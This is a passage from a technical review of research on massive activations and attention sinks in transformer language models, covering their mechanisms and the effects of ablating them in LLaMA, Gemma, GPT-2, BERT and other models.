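| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.23 | 0.16 | 2 | 1395 | − |

Mao and colleagues accept the assumption only for LLaMA2-7B, and only approximately. In QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, SiLU removes most of the gate vector. The growth can still be quadratic. The comparison covers thousands of neurons, most of which contribute little to the spike, and SiLU can leave the gates of the few that matter almost unchanged while pushing the others close to zero.

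The derivation by Mao and colleagues relies on exactly this behaviour. It varies one channel $i$ of the normalized input and holds the others fixed. If the channel has value $c$, the gate of neuron $j$ is $c\,W^{\text{gate}}_{ji}$ plus a constant, and its up-projection is $c\,W^{\text{up}}_{ji}$ plus another constant. As $c$ becomes large and positive, SiLU passes the gate almost unchanged if $W^{\text{gate}}_{ji}$ is positive and shuts it if $W^{\text{gate}}_{ji}$ is negative. The open neurons multiply two quantities that both grow with $c$, so

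$$F(x) = c^2\, y^* + \text{terms that grow more slowly}$$

where $y^*$ is a fixed combination of columns of $W_{\text{down}}$.

This holds for any input channel. The gating channel is special because its $y^*$ depends on very few columns. For channel 894 of Llama 3.2 1B, neuron 1417 alone accounts for 99.98% of the squared coefficients, and its column of $W_{\text{down}}$ has the same pattern as the massive activations. In the other five models, $y^*$ depends on two or three columns with similar shapes. In LLaMA2-7B, one of these columns belongs to neuron 7890, which Li and colleagues also found by looking at the lengths of weight rows.

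Mao and colleagues tested channel 894 on sequences of five random tokens. In one sequence, the first token entered the step-up block with a value of 8.8 in this channel and less than 2 in every other channel. The other four tokens had values between −0.8 and 1.0 in channel 894. Massive activations in this model reach about 400, so the block turns a moderate input into a value about 45 times larger.

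They then fed the block random numbers instead of a real token. Moving the largest number into channel 894 produced massive activations, but moving it into channel 0 or 1742 did not. When they drew from distributions with more extreme values, the largest output rose from about 40 to 400.

These results are compatible with a trigger direction if that direction lies mostly along one channel's axis. A large $c$ then makes $s \cdot x$ large, and its square grows as $c^2$. The pure quadratic form predicts a spike for both $x$ and $-x$, since the square is the same, but in the real block SiLU shuts the gates for one of the two signs. This explains why the gating channel must be positive in some models and negative in others.

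Mao and colleagues next tested whether the channel also controls the attention sink. In each of ten ordinary sentences, they overwrote only channel 894 of the first token, just before the step-up block of Llama 3.2 1B. They then measured the sink score, the average share of attention that the first token received in the next layer.

| Value of channel 894 | Sink score |
|---|---|
| 8.81 (unmodified average) | 0.89 |
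| Any setting from −2.5 up | about 0.89 |
| −7.5 and below | about 0.46 |

The score cannot fall to zero, because the average includes the first token's attention to itself, which is always 1.

Zero lies well inside the upper range, so setting the gating channel to zero leaves the sink in place. This limits the claim that this one channel controls the spike. If the channel were the only cause, $c^2$ would be zero at this setting and the spike would vanish. Either the other channels sustain a spike without it, or the sink can persist without the spike.

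The first possibility is plausible because the constants in the derivation are negligible only when $c$ is large. Suppose the other channels together have the same effect as 5 extra units in channel 894. The spike would then grow as $(c+5)^2$ and vanish at $c = -5$, in the middle of the observed transition. At $c = 0$ it would still be about 13% of its normal size, or roughly 50, which is large compared with ordinary values. The number 5 is a guess chosen to fit the sweep. Mao and colleagues illustrate the massive activations at settings of +25 and −25, so their examples don't show how large the activations are at zero.

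Channel 894 can trigger a spike in random inputs, and a sufficiently negative value in it switches the sink off, but other channels may also contribute. The search method would not reveal them, because it selects only one channel per model, the one in which the average first and second tokens differ most. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that in a few models the effect is spread over several channels or columns and may need a more complicated explanation.

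### The learned scales of RMSNorm

Part of the amplification happens in the normalization just before the feed-forward block. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi and colleagues call the layer where the spike first appears the Massive Emergence Layer, which is layer 7 in Qwen3-4B. In earlier layers, the normalization produces vectors of about the same length for the first token and the other tokens. In layer 7, the first token's vector comes out much longer.

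RMSNorm can do this only through its learned scales, because without them every output would have the same length. Shi and colleagues confirmed that an unusually large share of the first token's squared length is in the channels with the largest scales. Because the feed-forward block responds quadratically, doubling the scale on the gating channel would make the spike about four times as large. Sun, Canziani and colleagues include the scales in $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$, so their trigger direction also includes them.

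Shi and colleagues removed each component of layer 7 in turn to separate the two contributions. Without the normalization, the massive activations still appeared and persisted but were much smaller. Without the feed-forward block, large values still emerged in the middle layers and then faded. The team concludes that the feed-forward block is the main source of the massive activations and that the normalization regulates their size. The second result suggests that other layers can partly make up for a missing step-up block.

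Their list of emergence layers for ten models mostly agrees with other work. For example, it places the spike for Qwen3 8B in layer 7, which contains the step-up block 14 found by Sun, Canziani and colleagues. For Llama 3.1 8B, it gives layer 6 for the base model and layer 7 for the instruction-tuned version. These entries are harder to reconcile with other work, because Peng and colleagues found that the first token's vector in the base model is already very long and fixed in direction after two layers.

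### Why the spike lasts, and how late blocks cancel it

Any block after the step-up block could in principle subtract the spike. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues propose that most of these blocks don't because their input weights on the affected channels are unusually small, a property the paper calls read-blindness. For each channel, the researchers compared the squared size of the weights that multiply it with the average over all channels. In the 1.28B model, the squared size for massive channels is about a third of the average in the value matrices and 60% in the gate and up matrices. It is closer to the average, at about 80%, in the key matrices, which attention needs to single out the spike token. The matrices that write back to the residual stream show no reduction.

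The gate and up weights became distinctively small after 2,300 training steps, while the eigenvalues became distinctively large only after 4,500, so the reduction in weights does not seem to be a response to the finished amplifier. The reduction is only partial, and it is probably weaker in a typical layer, because the scores come from the layer where each channel's reduction is strongest. Even a third of the usual squared weight can have a considerable effect when a few channels dominate the normalized vector, so small weights may make a correction less likely but do not prevent one.

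The step-down block, which later cancels the spike, can use the same quadratic mechanism. In LLaMA2-7B, Sun, Canziani and colleagues found exceptionally large matrices $U_k$ only in the step-up and step-down blocks, and SiLU is close to the identity for spike tokens in both. For the step-down block to cancel the spike, the dominant eigenvalue of its $U_k$ in each affected channel must have the opposite sign to that of the step-up block.

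Matching the spike's size is harder. Since spike tokens look nearly the same after normalization, the step-down block should subtract nearly the same amount each time. But the largest activation in LLaMA2-7B varies enough between texts that subtracting a constant would often leave a remainder of 100 or more. A more exact cancellation would have to rely on small differences in the ordinary channels, whose normalized values shrink as the spike grows.

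Qwen3 14B cancels its spike with an attention block instead. At the first token, an attention block computes only a linear function of the normalized vector, so the cancellation does not require quadratic amplification. The vector already has large entries in known channels, and large enough weights can turn them into an equally large value of the opposite sign. Shi and colleagues also observed massive activations forming again at the first token in the last two layers of Qwen3-4B, but have no detailed explanation.

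## From the spike to the attention sink

After layer 2 of LLaMA2-7B, the first token's vector has two massive activations, which average 2,556.8 and −1,507.0. Normalization makes the input to the next attention block almost the same for every spike token, so later tokens can easily distinguish them from other tokens.

### The vector after normalization

The two averages must belong to the same token. Each channel always takes the same sign, so the opposite signs put them in different channels, and their ratio of 1.70 matches the ratio between the two channels of a single spike token. In a text without a full stop or newline, this can only be the first token, because no other token in LLaMA2-7B has massive activations. With 4,096 channels,

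$$\text{RMS}(h) \approx \sqrt{\frac{2556.8^2 + 1507.0^2}{4096}} \approx 46.4$$

This leaves out the other 4,094 channels, but even if all of them had magnitude 1, five times the median, the root mean square would rise by only about 0.01.

The model's other spike token can have much smaller values. In the hidden state that Sun, Chen and colleagues list for LLaMA2-7B, the second pair of values has magnitudes 802.0 and 477.3, giving a root mean square of 14.6. The table compares the two tokens without RMSNorm's learned scales.

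| Channel | First token | Normalized | Other spike token | Normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger spike channel | 2556.8 | 55.1 | 802.0 | 55.0 |
| Smaller spike channel | −1507.0 | −32.5 | −477.3 | −32.7 |
| Typical channel | 0.2 | 0.004 | 0.2 | 0.014 |

The spike channels' original values differ by a factor of three, but their normalized values agree to within 1%. Normalization also shrinks the typical channel at the first token almost to zero. A value of 0.2 would become 0.67 at an ordinary token with a root mean square of 0.3, about 150 times what it becomes at the first token. The attention block therefore receives very little of what the ordinary channels encode about the word.

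Sun, Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in the real model. In layer 3, the normalized vectors of both spike tokens have two distinct non-zero entries and little else. Phi-2, which uses LayerNorm, behaves similarly. Sun, Canziani and colleagues call such vectors sparse and near-constant. They compare massive activations to implicit parameters of the model, because the activations supply the same vector for every text, much as a stored weight would.

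### Keys and scores

If only two channels matter, the key of a spike token is approximately

$$k \approx 55.1\,w_a - 32.5\,w_b$$

where $w_a$ and $w_b$ are the columns of the head's key matrix $W_K$ for the two spike channels. Every spike token gets nearly this same key, apart from a rotation that LLaMA models apply to queries and keys according to position. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the keys of spike tokens typically occupy only one or two dimensions, while those of ordinary tokens spread over many more.

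The score between a query and a key depends on both lengths and on the angle between them:

$$\frac{q \cdot k}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} = \frac{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert k\rVert \cos\theta}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that the first token attracts attention because its keys point in nearly the same direction as the queries, even though those keys are much shorter than other tokens' keys. In LLaMA2-7B, many scores between ordinary tokens are negative, while scores for spike tokens are slightly positive. A modest gap in scores is enough to concentrate attention on one token. If the first token scores 1 and a hundred other tokens score −5 each, the first token gets 80% of the attention after the softmax.

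Not every head works this way. Sun, Canziani and colleagues distinguish sink heads, where the queries of ordinary tokens lie closer to the spike token's key than to other keys, from heads where the queries are about equally far from the two kinds of key. They illustrate this with a two-dimensional projection of one head of each kind, which is weak evidence because such projections distort distances.

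Their training runs provide a better test. If a sink requires spike keys and ordinary keys to occupy separate regions, it should be harder to form in a head with few dimensions. They measured the sink ratio, the share of heads whose average attention to the first token exceeds a threshold (often 30%). The ratio fell from 46.0% with 128 dimensions per head to 4.1% with 8. The smaller heads also raised the model's perplexity from 10.1 to 11.3, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of geometry.

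### Values and the implicit bias

The value vectors of spike tokens are nearly identical for the same reason as the keys. Call their common value $v^*$. If a later token $i$ gives spike tokens a total weight of $s_i$, the head's output splits into two parts:

$$o_i \approx s_i\,v^* + (1 - s_i)\,r_i$$

Here $r_i$ is the weighted average of the ordinary tokens' value vectors. When $s_i$ is 0.9, the head adds 0.9 times a fixed vector and 0.1 times $r_i$.

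Sun, Chen and colleagues measured the spike tokens' contribution in LLaMA2-7B on the text "Summer is warm. Winter is cold.", where the spike tokens are "Summer" and the first full stop. The contribution was nearly the same at every later token. When they repeated the measurement with four other texts at layers 3, 15 and 30, the contributions within each layer were again very similar. They therefore describe massive activations as an implicit bias. A linear layer $Wx + b$ has an explicit bias $b$, which it adds for every input. LLaMA2's attention has no such parameter, but with a spike token it still adds a nearly constant vector.

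Vision transformers provide further support. Some have registers, extra learned tokens that correspond to no part of the image. In the largest DINOv2 model with registers, all the massive activations are in one register, which also receives most of the attention from the token that summarizes the image. Sun, Chen and colleagues replaced every register's vector, at every layer, with its average over 10,000 images, and accuracy changed by at most 0.2 percentage points across four model sizes. So the registers can work without carrying any information about the particular image.

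However, a sink probably does more than add a constant. When Sun, Chen and colleagues trained a GPT-2 with a learned constant added to each head's output, it still developed massive activations. The formula suggests this is because attention to a spike token scales down $r_i$ as well as adding $v^*$, and a separate constant can't do that scaling. If $v^*$ is short, the scaling is the main effect. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* found that the first token's values are much shorter than other tokens' values.

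RMSNorm gives every vector the same length before the learned scales, so short value vectors must result from the scales or the weights. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues found unusually small weights on massive channels, especially in the value matrices, which fits this explanation.

### A place for idle heads

The most common explanation of sinks starts from this scaling. A head's attention weights must sum to 1 even when no token is relevant, so the head can put them on a token with a short value vector, which leaves the residual stream almost unchanged.

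*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes a head in Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the beginning-of-sequence marker. In the paper's example, the marker has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe has the longest. This head is in the first layer, before any feed-forward block could have written a spike, so the example shows that idle heads use sinks but not that doing so requires massive activations.

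Induction heads behave similarly. When a sequence repeats, these heads attend to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (Li, 2026) reports three in GPT-2 that put 79% to 97% of their attention on the first token in ordinary text. On random sequences repeated twice, induction heads put 84% to 93% of their attention on the matching tokens during the second copy.

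If attention sinks let a head switch off, a model with an explicit switch should not need sinks. Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested this by multiplying attention outputs by learned gates in models trained from scratch. A separate gate for each head, computed from the current token's vector, cut the sink ratio from 46.0% to 6.4% and left perplexity at 10.1. A gate that did not depend on the input lowered the ratio only to 41.3%, and an input-dependent gate shared by all heads lowered it only to 31.2%. This is good evidence that sinks switch off each head separately, depending on the text.

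### Mixing between tokens

Barbero and colleagues propose a reason why having many idle heads might be useful. Attention replaces separate vectors with weighted averages, and repeated averaging tends to make tokens alike. They call the harmful extreme over-mixing. To measure mixing, they ask how much a small change to token $i$ at the start affects token $j$ after $L$ layers, and prove a bound of the form

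$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial h_j^{(L)}}{\partial h_i^{(0)}} \right\rVert \le C^L \sum_{\text{paths } i \to j}\; \prod_{\ell=1}^{L} \bar{\alpha}^{(\ell)}$$

The constant $C$ limits how strongly any layer can amplify a change. Each path runs from token $i$ to token $j$, and $\bar{\alpha}^{(\ell)}$ is the attention weight on the path's step through layer $\ell$, summed over heads. If the step stays at the same token, $\bar{\alpha}^{(\ell)}$ includes an extra term. The bound treats the attention weights as fixed.

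The first token can't pass on a change made to a later token, because it attends only to itself. Attention to the first token therefore leaves less weight for passing the change between later tokens. If each layer has one head and every later token gives the first token 90% of its attention, at most 10% remains for each step between later tokens. The attention weights along a path with three such steps multiply to at most 0.001.

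To test this, the team changed one word in a text, such as "greatest" to "best", and followed the effect through Gemma 7B. The effect spread much further when they removed the beginning-of-sequence marker. This isn't a fair comparison, though, because removing the marker also makes the model perform much worse overall. Owen and colleagues found that Gemma 7B barely works without it. In one of the small models that Barbero and colleagues trained with the marker always first, removing it raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56.

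The theory also predicts more sinks in larger models. Barbero and colleagues measured the share of heads in Llama 3.1 models that give the marker at least 80% of their attention on average. It was 46% in the 8B model, 73% in the 70B model and 78% in the 405B model. The results match the prediction, but larger models also have more heads, and perhaps more of them are specialized and therefore usually idle.

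Li removed the part of each head's attention matrix that copies the first token and calculated how strongly the rest could amplify differences between tokens. As a control, Li shuffled the weights within each row. Amplification was below the control in about 86% of heads in GPT-2 and Pythia-410m and in 99.7% of heads in Llama 3 8B. Sinks seem to dampen what passes between tokens, but these calculations omit the value matrices and feed-forward blocks. It is also unclear how much damping a model needs, because the residual connection already preserves much of each token's own vector.

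### Short-range context

Sun, Canziani and colleagues suggest instead that the sink could let a head ignore distant text when only the last few words matter. They observed that sink heads attend mostly to nearby tokens, apart from the sink itself. To test this explanation, they trained 7B models with the loss computed only at certain positions, which controls how much context the model has for the predictions it is trained on.

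| Positions included in the loss | Sink ratio | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 1–256 | 42.1% | 12.4 |
| 1–1,024 | 46.3% | 10.6 |
| 1–4,096 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| 1,024–4,096 | 13.0% | 10.1 |
| 2,048–4,096 | 1.2% | 10.6 |

The maximum length made little difference, but leaving out the short contexts removed most of the sinks. This seems to conflict with Barbero and colleagues, who trained models of about 120 million parameters and found almost no sinks at a context length of 128, but more sinks at longer lengths. Both results can be right if the effect of length levels off after a few hundred tokens. The shortest maximum in the table is 256, and the smaller models also showed some levelling off.

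The last two rows are harder to reconcile with the over-mixing theory. If long contexts cause over-mixing, a model trained only on long contexts should need sinks the most, yet these models have the fewest. The theory could still be right if the sinks moved to other tokens. The usual sink ratio counts only attention to the first token, and these models have at least a thousand early tokens whose predictions don't affect the loss, any of which could serve as sinks. Massive activations didn't disappear, since the largest value in the 1,024–4,096 model was 38,470, ten times the normal level. Measuring attention to all the early tokens would show whether the sinks moved.

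### Compression in the middle layers

*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) connects sinks to a change in entropy across layers. In many models, this entropy falls sharply in the middle layers and recovers near the end. It is computed from the singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ of a matrix $X$ whose rows are the vectors of all tokens. Each singular value corresponds to one of a set of perpendicular directions, and $\sigma_j^2 / \sum_k \sigma_k^2$ is the share of the rows' total squared length that lies along the $j$-th direction. The entropy of these shares is low when a few directions dominate.

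A massive activation is enough to cause the fall. The square of the largest singular value is the maximum of $\sum_i (x_i \cdot u)^2$ over all vectors $u$ of length 1. Choosing $u$ along the first token $x_0$ gives

$$\sigma_1^2 \;\ge\; \lVert x_0 \rVert^2 + \sum_{i \ne 0} \lVert x_i \rVert^2 \cos^2\theta_i$$

where $\theta_i$ is the angle between token $i$ and the first token. In the LLaMA2-7B example, $\lVert x_0 \rVert^2$ is about 8.8 million. An ordinary token with a root mean square of 0.5 has a squared length of about 1,000, so a thousand of them add up to about 1 million. A single direction then holds at least 90% of the total.

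Across six models, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that entropy falls and sinks appear at the layers where the first token's vector becomes very long. Changes in that length had a correlation of −0.9 with entropy and 0.58 with the share of sink heads. In two Pythia models, all three emerged together at around training step 1,000. They propose that models mix information between tokens in the first fifth of their layers, compress it until about 85% of the way through while sinks limit further mixing, and then refine each token for prediction.

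The theorem is correct, but it is weak evidence that the model compresses the text. It holds even if the other thousand vectors are random, because one huge row dominates the matrix. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues report that the sum over the other tokens is small compared with the first term. Their evidence for useful compression is that simple classifiers trained on a model's vectors work best between 25% and 75% of its depth. That range overlaps with the layers that have massive activations, but many other things also change with depth. Recomputing the entropy without the first token would test more directly whether the rest of the text is compressed.

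### Other routes to a sink

A sink can also rely on parts that LLaMA models don't have. GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to each token's lookup vector, and its queries include a learned bias $b_Q$. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, expanded the attention score and found a term that is the same for every query:

$$\Delta_j = b_Q \cdot (W_K\, x_j)$$

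This term acts as a fixed bonus for attending to token $j$, and it is exceptionally large for the first token. The first feed-forward block turns the first position vector into one with very large values in channels 138, 378 and 447, and the query bias and key weights together respond most strongly to those channels. GPT-2 therefore does use massive activations, but they come from the position vector and affect attention through the query bias.

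The team tested each part on 300 texts of 40 tokens and measured the average attention from tokens in the second half of each text to the first token.

| Change to GPT-2 | Attention to the first token |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Set all query biases to zero | 0.251 |
| Give the first token the second position vector | 0.017 |
| Set the first token's lookup vector to zero | 0.561 |
| Set the key weights on the three spike channels to zero | 0.367 |
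| Set the key weights on three random channels to zero | 0.563 |

GPT-2's sink depends on the first token's position vector, regardless of which word is there. The spike channels contribute, but about 65% of the sink remains when the key weights are changed so that these channels can't affect the keys. Li held the same three channels at ordinary values throughout GPT-2 and the sink stayed intact, although the equivalent change removed it in Llama 3 8B. Normalization may explain why Li's change did less to GPT-2's sink than the change to the key weights. Once the spike is gone from the residual stream, normalization no longer divides the first token's other channels by a huge number, so what remains of the position signal can reach the keys at full strength.

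Ran-Milo and colleagues point out that other models form sinks without query biases, without feed-forward blocks or without position encoding. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that training with different normalization can shrink the spikes and leave the sinks in place. In a small pilot experiment, *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) found that a changed residual connection reduced the largest activations by 60% without reducing attention to the sink. Some models have additional sinks, which *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) describes as fundamentally different from the one at the beginning-of-sequence marker.

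## What breaks when the values are changed

When Li holds GPT-2's three spike channels at ordinary values, the attention sink remains but the model's predictions become much worse. Either the spikes do more than create sinks, or the edit damages something besides the spikes. Other researchers have deleted single values, whole channels and the weights that produce the spikes. Their results narrow the possibilities, but the damage varies so much between models that one explanation is unlikely to fit them all.

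### Deleting single values

Sun, Chen and colleagues made the most precise edit. In LLaMA2-7B, they set the massive activations to zero at the output of layer 2, where these first appear, and let the remaining layers run as usual. They did the same at layer 4 of LLaMA2-13B. They then measured perplexity on WikiText, web pages (C4) and books (PG-19), and average accuracy on five multiple-choice tests.

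| Model | Massive activations | WikiText | C4 | PG-19 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | Unchanged | 5.47 | 7.85 | 8.57 | 68.95% |
| LLaMA2-7B | Set to zero | infinite | infinite | infinite | 36.75% |
| LLaMA2-7B | Set to their mean | 5.47 | 7.86 | 8.59 | 68.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Unchanged | 4.88 | 7.22 | 7.16 | 71.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Set to zero | 5,729 | 5,526 | 4,759 | 37.50% |
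| LLaMA2-13B | Set to their mean | 4.88 | 7.22 | 7.16 | 71.92% |

Three of the five tests have two answer choices and the other two have four, so random guessing would average about 40%. Both models fall to that level. On WikiText, the cross-entropy of LLaMA2-13B rises from 1.59 to 8.65, not far below the 10.4 that uniform guessing over the vocabulary would give.

The infinite perplexities for LLaMA2-7B are probably due to rounding, because perplexity is infinite if the probability of even one correct token rounds to zero. Owen and colleagues repeated the experiment on this model and measured a perplexity of 8,115 on WikiText.

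Replacing the values with their means over 100 other texts is harmless because the later blocks still receive almost their usual input. As a control, Sun, Chen and colleagues zeroed the same number of values near the median, and performance did not drop.

### Models that survive the deletion

Sun, Chen and colleagues tested only two models, both from the LLaMA2 family. Owen and colleagues made the same edits in 17 models with massive activations. The table shows their WikiText results with the beginning-of-sequence marker in place. The last column expresses the change in perplexity as a change in cross-entropy.

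| Model | Intact perplexity | Perplexity after zeroing | Rise in cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 6.40 | 2.76 × 10²⁴ | 54.4 |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 4.99 | 2.62 × 10⁷ | 15.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 7.26 | 18,441 | 7.8 |
| OLMo 7B | 7.14 | 15,550 | 7.7 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 7.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 9.07 | 6,249 | 6.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6.88 | 172 | 3.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 8.05 | 102 | 2.5 |
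| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 110 | 2.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 0.11 |
| Falcon 2 11B | 4.91 | 5.28 | 0.07 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 9.79 | 10.21 | 0.04 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 0.02 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 5.49 | 5.52 | 0.01 |
| GPT-2 | 30.42 | 30.57 | 0.00 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 | 0.00 |
| Phi-2 | 64.40 | 64.30 | 0.00 |

Six models break completely and three get much worse, but the other eight lose very little. Mean ablation is nearly harmless in all of them.

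The size of massive activations doesn't predict how much damage removing them does. Gemma 3 models have massive activations above 65,536, but removing them barely affects the 1B and 12B versions. Whether the feed-forward block is gated is also a poor predictor. Four of the five models without a gated block still work after the removal, but so do four of the twelve with one.

Owen and colleagues found no clear indicator of which models break, only a weak pattern. The models that break tend to have massive activations that rise within a few early layers, stay flat and fall at the end. Falcon-7B, whose values change slightly more gradually, degrades moderately, and Falcon 2 11B, whose values climb in several steps, degrades little. Gemma 7B is an exception, because it breaks even though its values spike at the last layer.

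This pattern may reflect the edit more than the models. Owen and colleagues edited only the layer where massive activations first appear, which removes nearly the whole spike in LLaMA2-7B but only an early part of it in Phi-2, OPT and Falcon 2 11B. Those three models may tolerate losing the early part but still break if the rest is removed. Zeroing the values again after every layer would test this.

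The Phi-2 result also needs some caution. Phi-2's intact perplexity is more than twice GPT-2's, although Phi-2 is a much larger and newer model, so the set-up may not suit it. Zeroing can also do more damage on other text, even in a model where it has little effect on WikiText. On books, it raises the cross-entropy of Gemma 3 1B by 0.24, several times the rise on WikiText, and that of Falcon 2 11B by 0.18, more than twice the rise on WikiText.

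### Disabling whole channels

The older experiments on BERT remove far more than a few activation values. Kovaleva and colleagues set an outlier dimension's LayerNorm scale and bias to zero in every layer. Because BERT normalizes each layer's output, this makes the dimension exactly zero for every token in every layer's output. BERT-base has 12 layers, so disabling one dimension changes 24 parameters. Disabling both outlier dimensions changes 48 of about 110 million parameters, or 0.00004%.

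The metric was the cross-entropy of filling in masked words on WikiText. For the control, the same number of random channels were disabled, and the results were averaged over 1,000 draws.

| Model | Parameters zeroed | Intact | Random channels | Outlier dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-small | 16 | 2.26 | 2.28 | 2.93 |
| BERT-medium | 32 | 2.00 | 2.04 | 3.21 |
| BERT-base | 48 | 2.30 | 2.31 | 4.53 |
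| BERT-large | 144 | 2.28 | 2.29 | 5.49 |
| Multilingual BERT | 72 | 1.93 | 1.96 | 6.92 |
| RoBERTa | 48 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 7.85 |

RoBERTa lost the ability to guess masked words and, in one example about the film *Ghostbusters*, also replaced many of the visible words with unrelated ones. With two random channels disabled instead, it guessed the masked words about as well as the intact model.

The damage builds up over layers. Disabling the two BERT-base channels in only the first or only the last layer had little effect. Disabling them in the last two layers raised the loss from 2.30 to 2.67, and disabling them in progressively more of the earlier layers raised it further.

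Kovaleva and colleagues also tested copies of BERT-base that they had trained further on individual language tasks. Removing channels 308 and 381 together lowered the score for judging how similar two sentences are by 44.1 points. Removing channel 308 alone hurt this task far more than removing channel 381 alone, but channel 381 mattered more for judging whether a sentence is grammatical.

When the team disabled the channels before the further training instead of after, no task lost more than 2.9 points. So the model needs these channels only as long as its other weights depend on them, and a short period of training is enough for it to learn to work without them.

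The effect in GPT-2 depends on how many channels are removed. GPT-2 has no LayerNorm at the end of each layer, so channels were removed by zeroing the feed-forward weights that write to them. Removing one channel from a large version of GPT-2 raised its loss only from 3.0 to 3.2, but removing six multiplied its perplexity by more than 300, which adds about 5.7 to the cross-entropy.

*Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency* (Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues, 2022) replicated the BERT results with five separately fine-tuned copies of the model. Removing the two outlier dimensions lowered average accuracy from 84.5% to 58.4% on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Average accuracy stayed at 84.5% when two random dimensions were removed instead.

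Puccetti and colleagues also changed the definition of an outlier dimension. They found that disabling some channels with unusually large parameters did no special harm, so they count a channel as an outlier dimension only if removing it does at least five times as much damage on a representative task. Outlier dimensions are therefore harmful to remove partly because of how they are defined. The more useful finding is that large parameters alone don't make a channel important.

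A vision transformer was less sensitive. Disabling its two outlier dimensions lowered its accuracy from 92.5% to 84.9% on images from 100 classes, but only from 98.6% to 98.5% on images from 10 classes. Puccetti and colleagues suggest that ten classes may be different enough for the model to tell apart without those dimensions. They found no outlier dimensions in one protein sequence model and one audio model.

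### The link to token frequency

Those two models have vocabularies of only 30 to 40 items, while a language model has tens of thousands, a few very common and most rare. Puccetti and colleagues therefore suspected that outlier dimensions are related to how often each token occurs in the training text.

Without its outlier dimensions, BERT-base predicts common tokens too often and rare ones too seldom. In the intact model, tokens that are frequent in the training text tend to have larger values in the outlier dimensions. Frequency correlates much less with values in randomly chosen dimensions. For outlier dimension 381, the correlation is strongest in layers 4 to 6, where disabling the dimension also does the most harm.

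Channel 308 fits the frequency explanation less well, because its correlation with frequency is strongest in the early layers, but disabling it hurts masked-word prediction most in layers near the end. Either the channel encodes something besides frequency, or later layers use the frequency information indirectly.

The outlier dimensions also affect attention. BERT has heads in which nearly every token attends to a few common ones, such as punctuation or the special tokens that mark the start and end of the input. In an example from layer 10, this pattern disappeared when Puccetti and colleagues disabled both outlier dimensions. Across 1,500 texts, tokens with large values in these dimensions tended to receive more attention, except in some early and final layers. This resembles the link between massive activations and attention sinks in later models.

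One experiment tested whether frequency causes the outlier dimensions by training three copies of BERT-medium from the same starting weights on differently prepared text. It then measured each copy's accuracy on MNLI with one outlier dimension disabled, the one whose loss does the most harm.

| Training text | Intact accuracy | Accuracy without the channel |
|---|---|---|
| A separator token after every sentence | 79.6% | 66.9% |
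| A separator token only every 256 tokens | 79.2% | 47.4% |
| A separator after every sentence, and half the occurrences of common tokens replaced by rare ones | 76.8% | 74.4% |

Making common tokens less common in the training text nearly removed the effect. But it also turned much of that text into nonsense, and the resulting model was worse even before any values were changed. Puccetti and colleagues acknowledge that this could partly explain the smaller drop in performance.

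The second row is harder to reconcile with the idea that very frequent special tokens drive the effect. Its training text had about a tenth as many separators as the first, yet disabling one channel did much more damage. Puccetti and colleagues suggest that this model relied more on its outlier dimension because it had only one that caused damage when disabled, whereas the first model had two. Chance could also explain some of the difference, since there was only one training run for each kind of text.

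It is unclear how far the frequency link applies to massive activations in newer models. In LLaMA2-7B, position matters more, since almost any token has massive activations when it comes first. Frequency could still help explain why full stops and newlines have them later in the text.

### Deleting the weights behind the spike

A researcher can also delete the weights that produce the spike. Removing the five most active neurons from one early feed-forward block ruins Llama 3 8B, and Oh and colleagues repeated the test in two larger models. For comparison, they kept these five neurons and zeroed the gate and up rows of all the others in the block, which removes thousands of times as many weights.

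| Model | Layer | Intact perplexity | Five neurons removed | Only those five kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 2 of 32 | 5.75 | 104.57 | 10.15 |
| Llama 3 70B | 4 of 80 | 2.68 | 11,136 | 3.47 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 of 126 | 1.41 | 1,786 | 2.47 |

Average accuracy on the same five multiple-choice tests fell to about 38–39% in all three models, which is again close to guessing. Greater size did not protect against the edit, even though the five neurons hold only 0.00004% of the largest model's parameters.

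Keeping only the five neurons shows that the block's contribution to the spike matters more than everything else the block does. But the 70B model still lost 20.7 points of accuracy, even though its perplexity rose only to 3.47.

Other model families react differently. Mixtral-8x7B has eight alternative feed-forward blocks per layer and uses two for each token. Its performance declined considerably only when Oh and colleagues removed 50 neurons from the most active block. In the Phi-3 family, the damage depended on the model's size. They suggest that longer training with dropout, which randomly switches off part of the network, could have made the larger model less dependent on a few neurons.

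Gemma 2 models kept their accuracy even without any of the gate and up weights in the affected layer. By contrast, Owen and colleagues raised the perplexity of Gemma 2 2B from 8 to 102 by zeroing its massive activations. The results may differ because one team removed weights and the other removed the activations themselves. Values in Gemma 2 2B tend to rise across the layers, so other blocks could produce most of the spike after one block has lost its weights. Multiple-choice accuracy can also stay high when perplexity rises.

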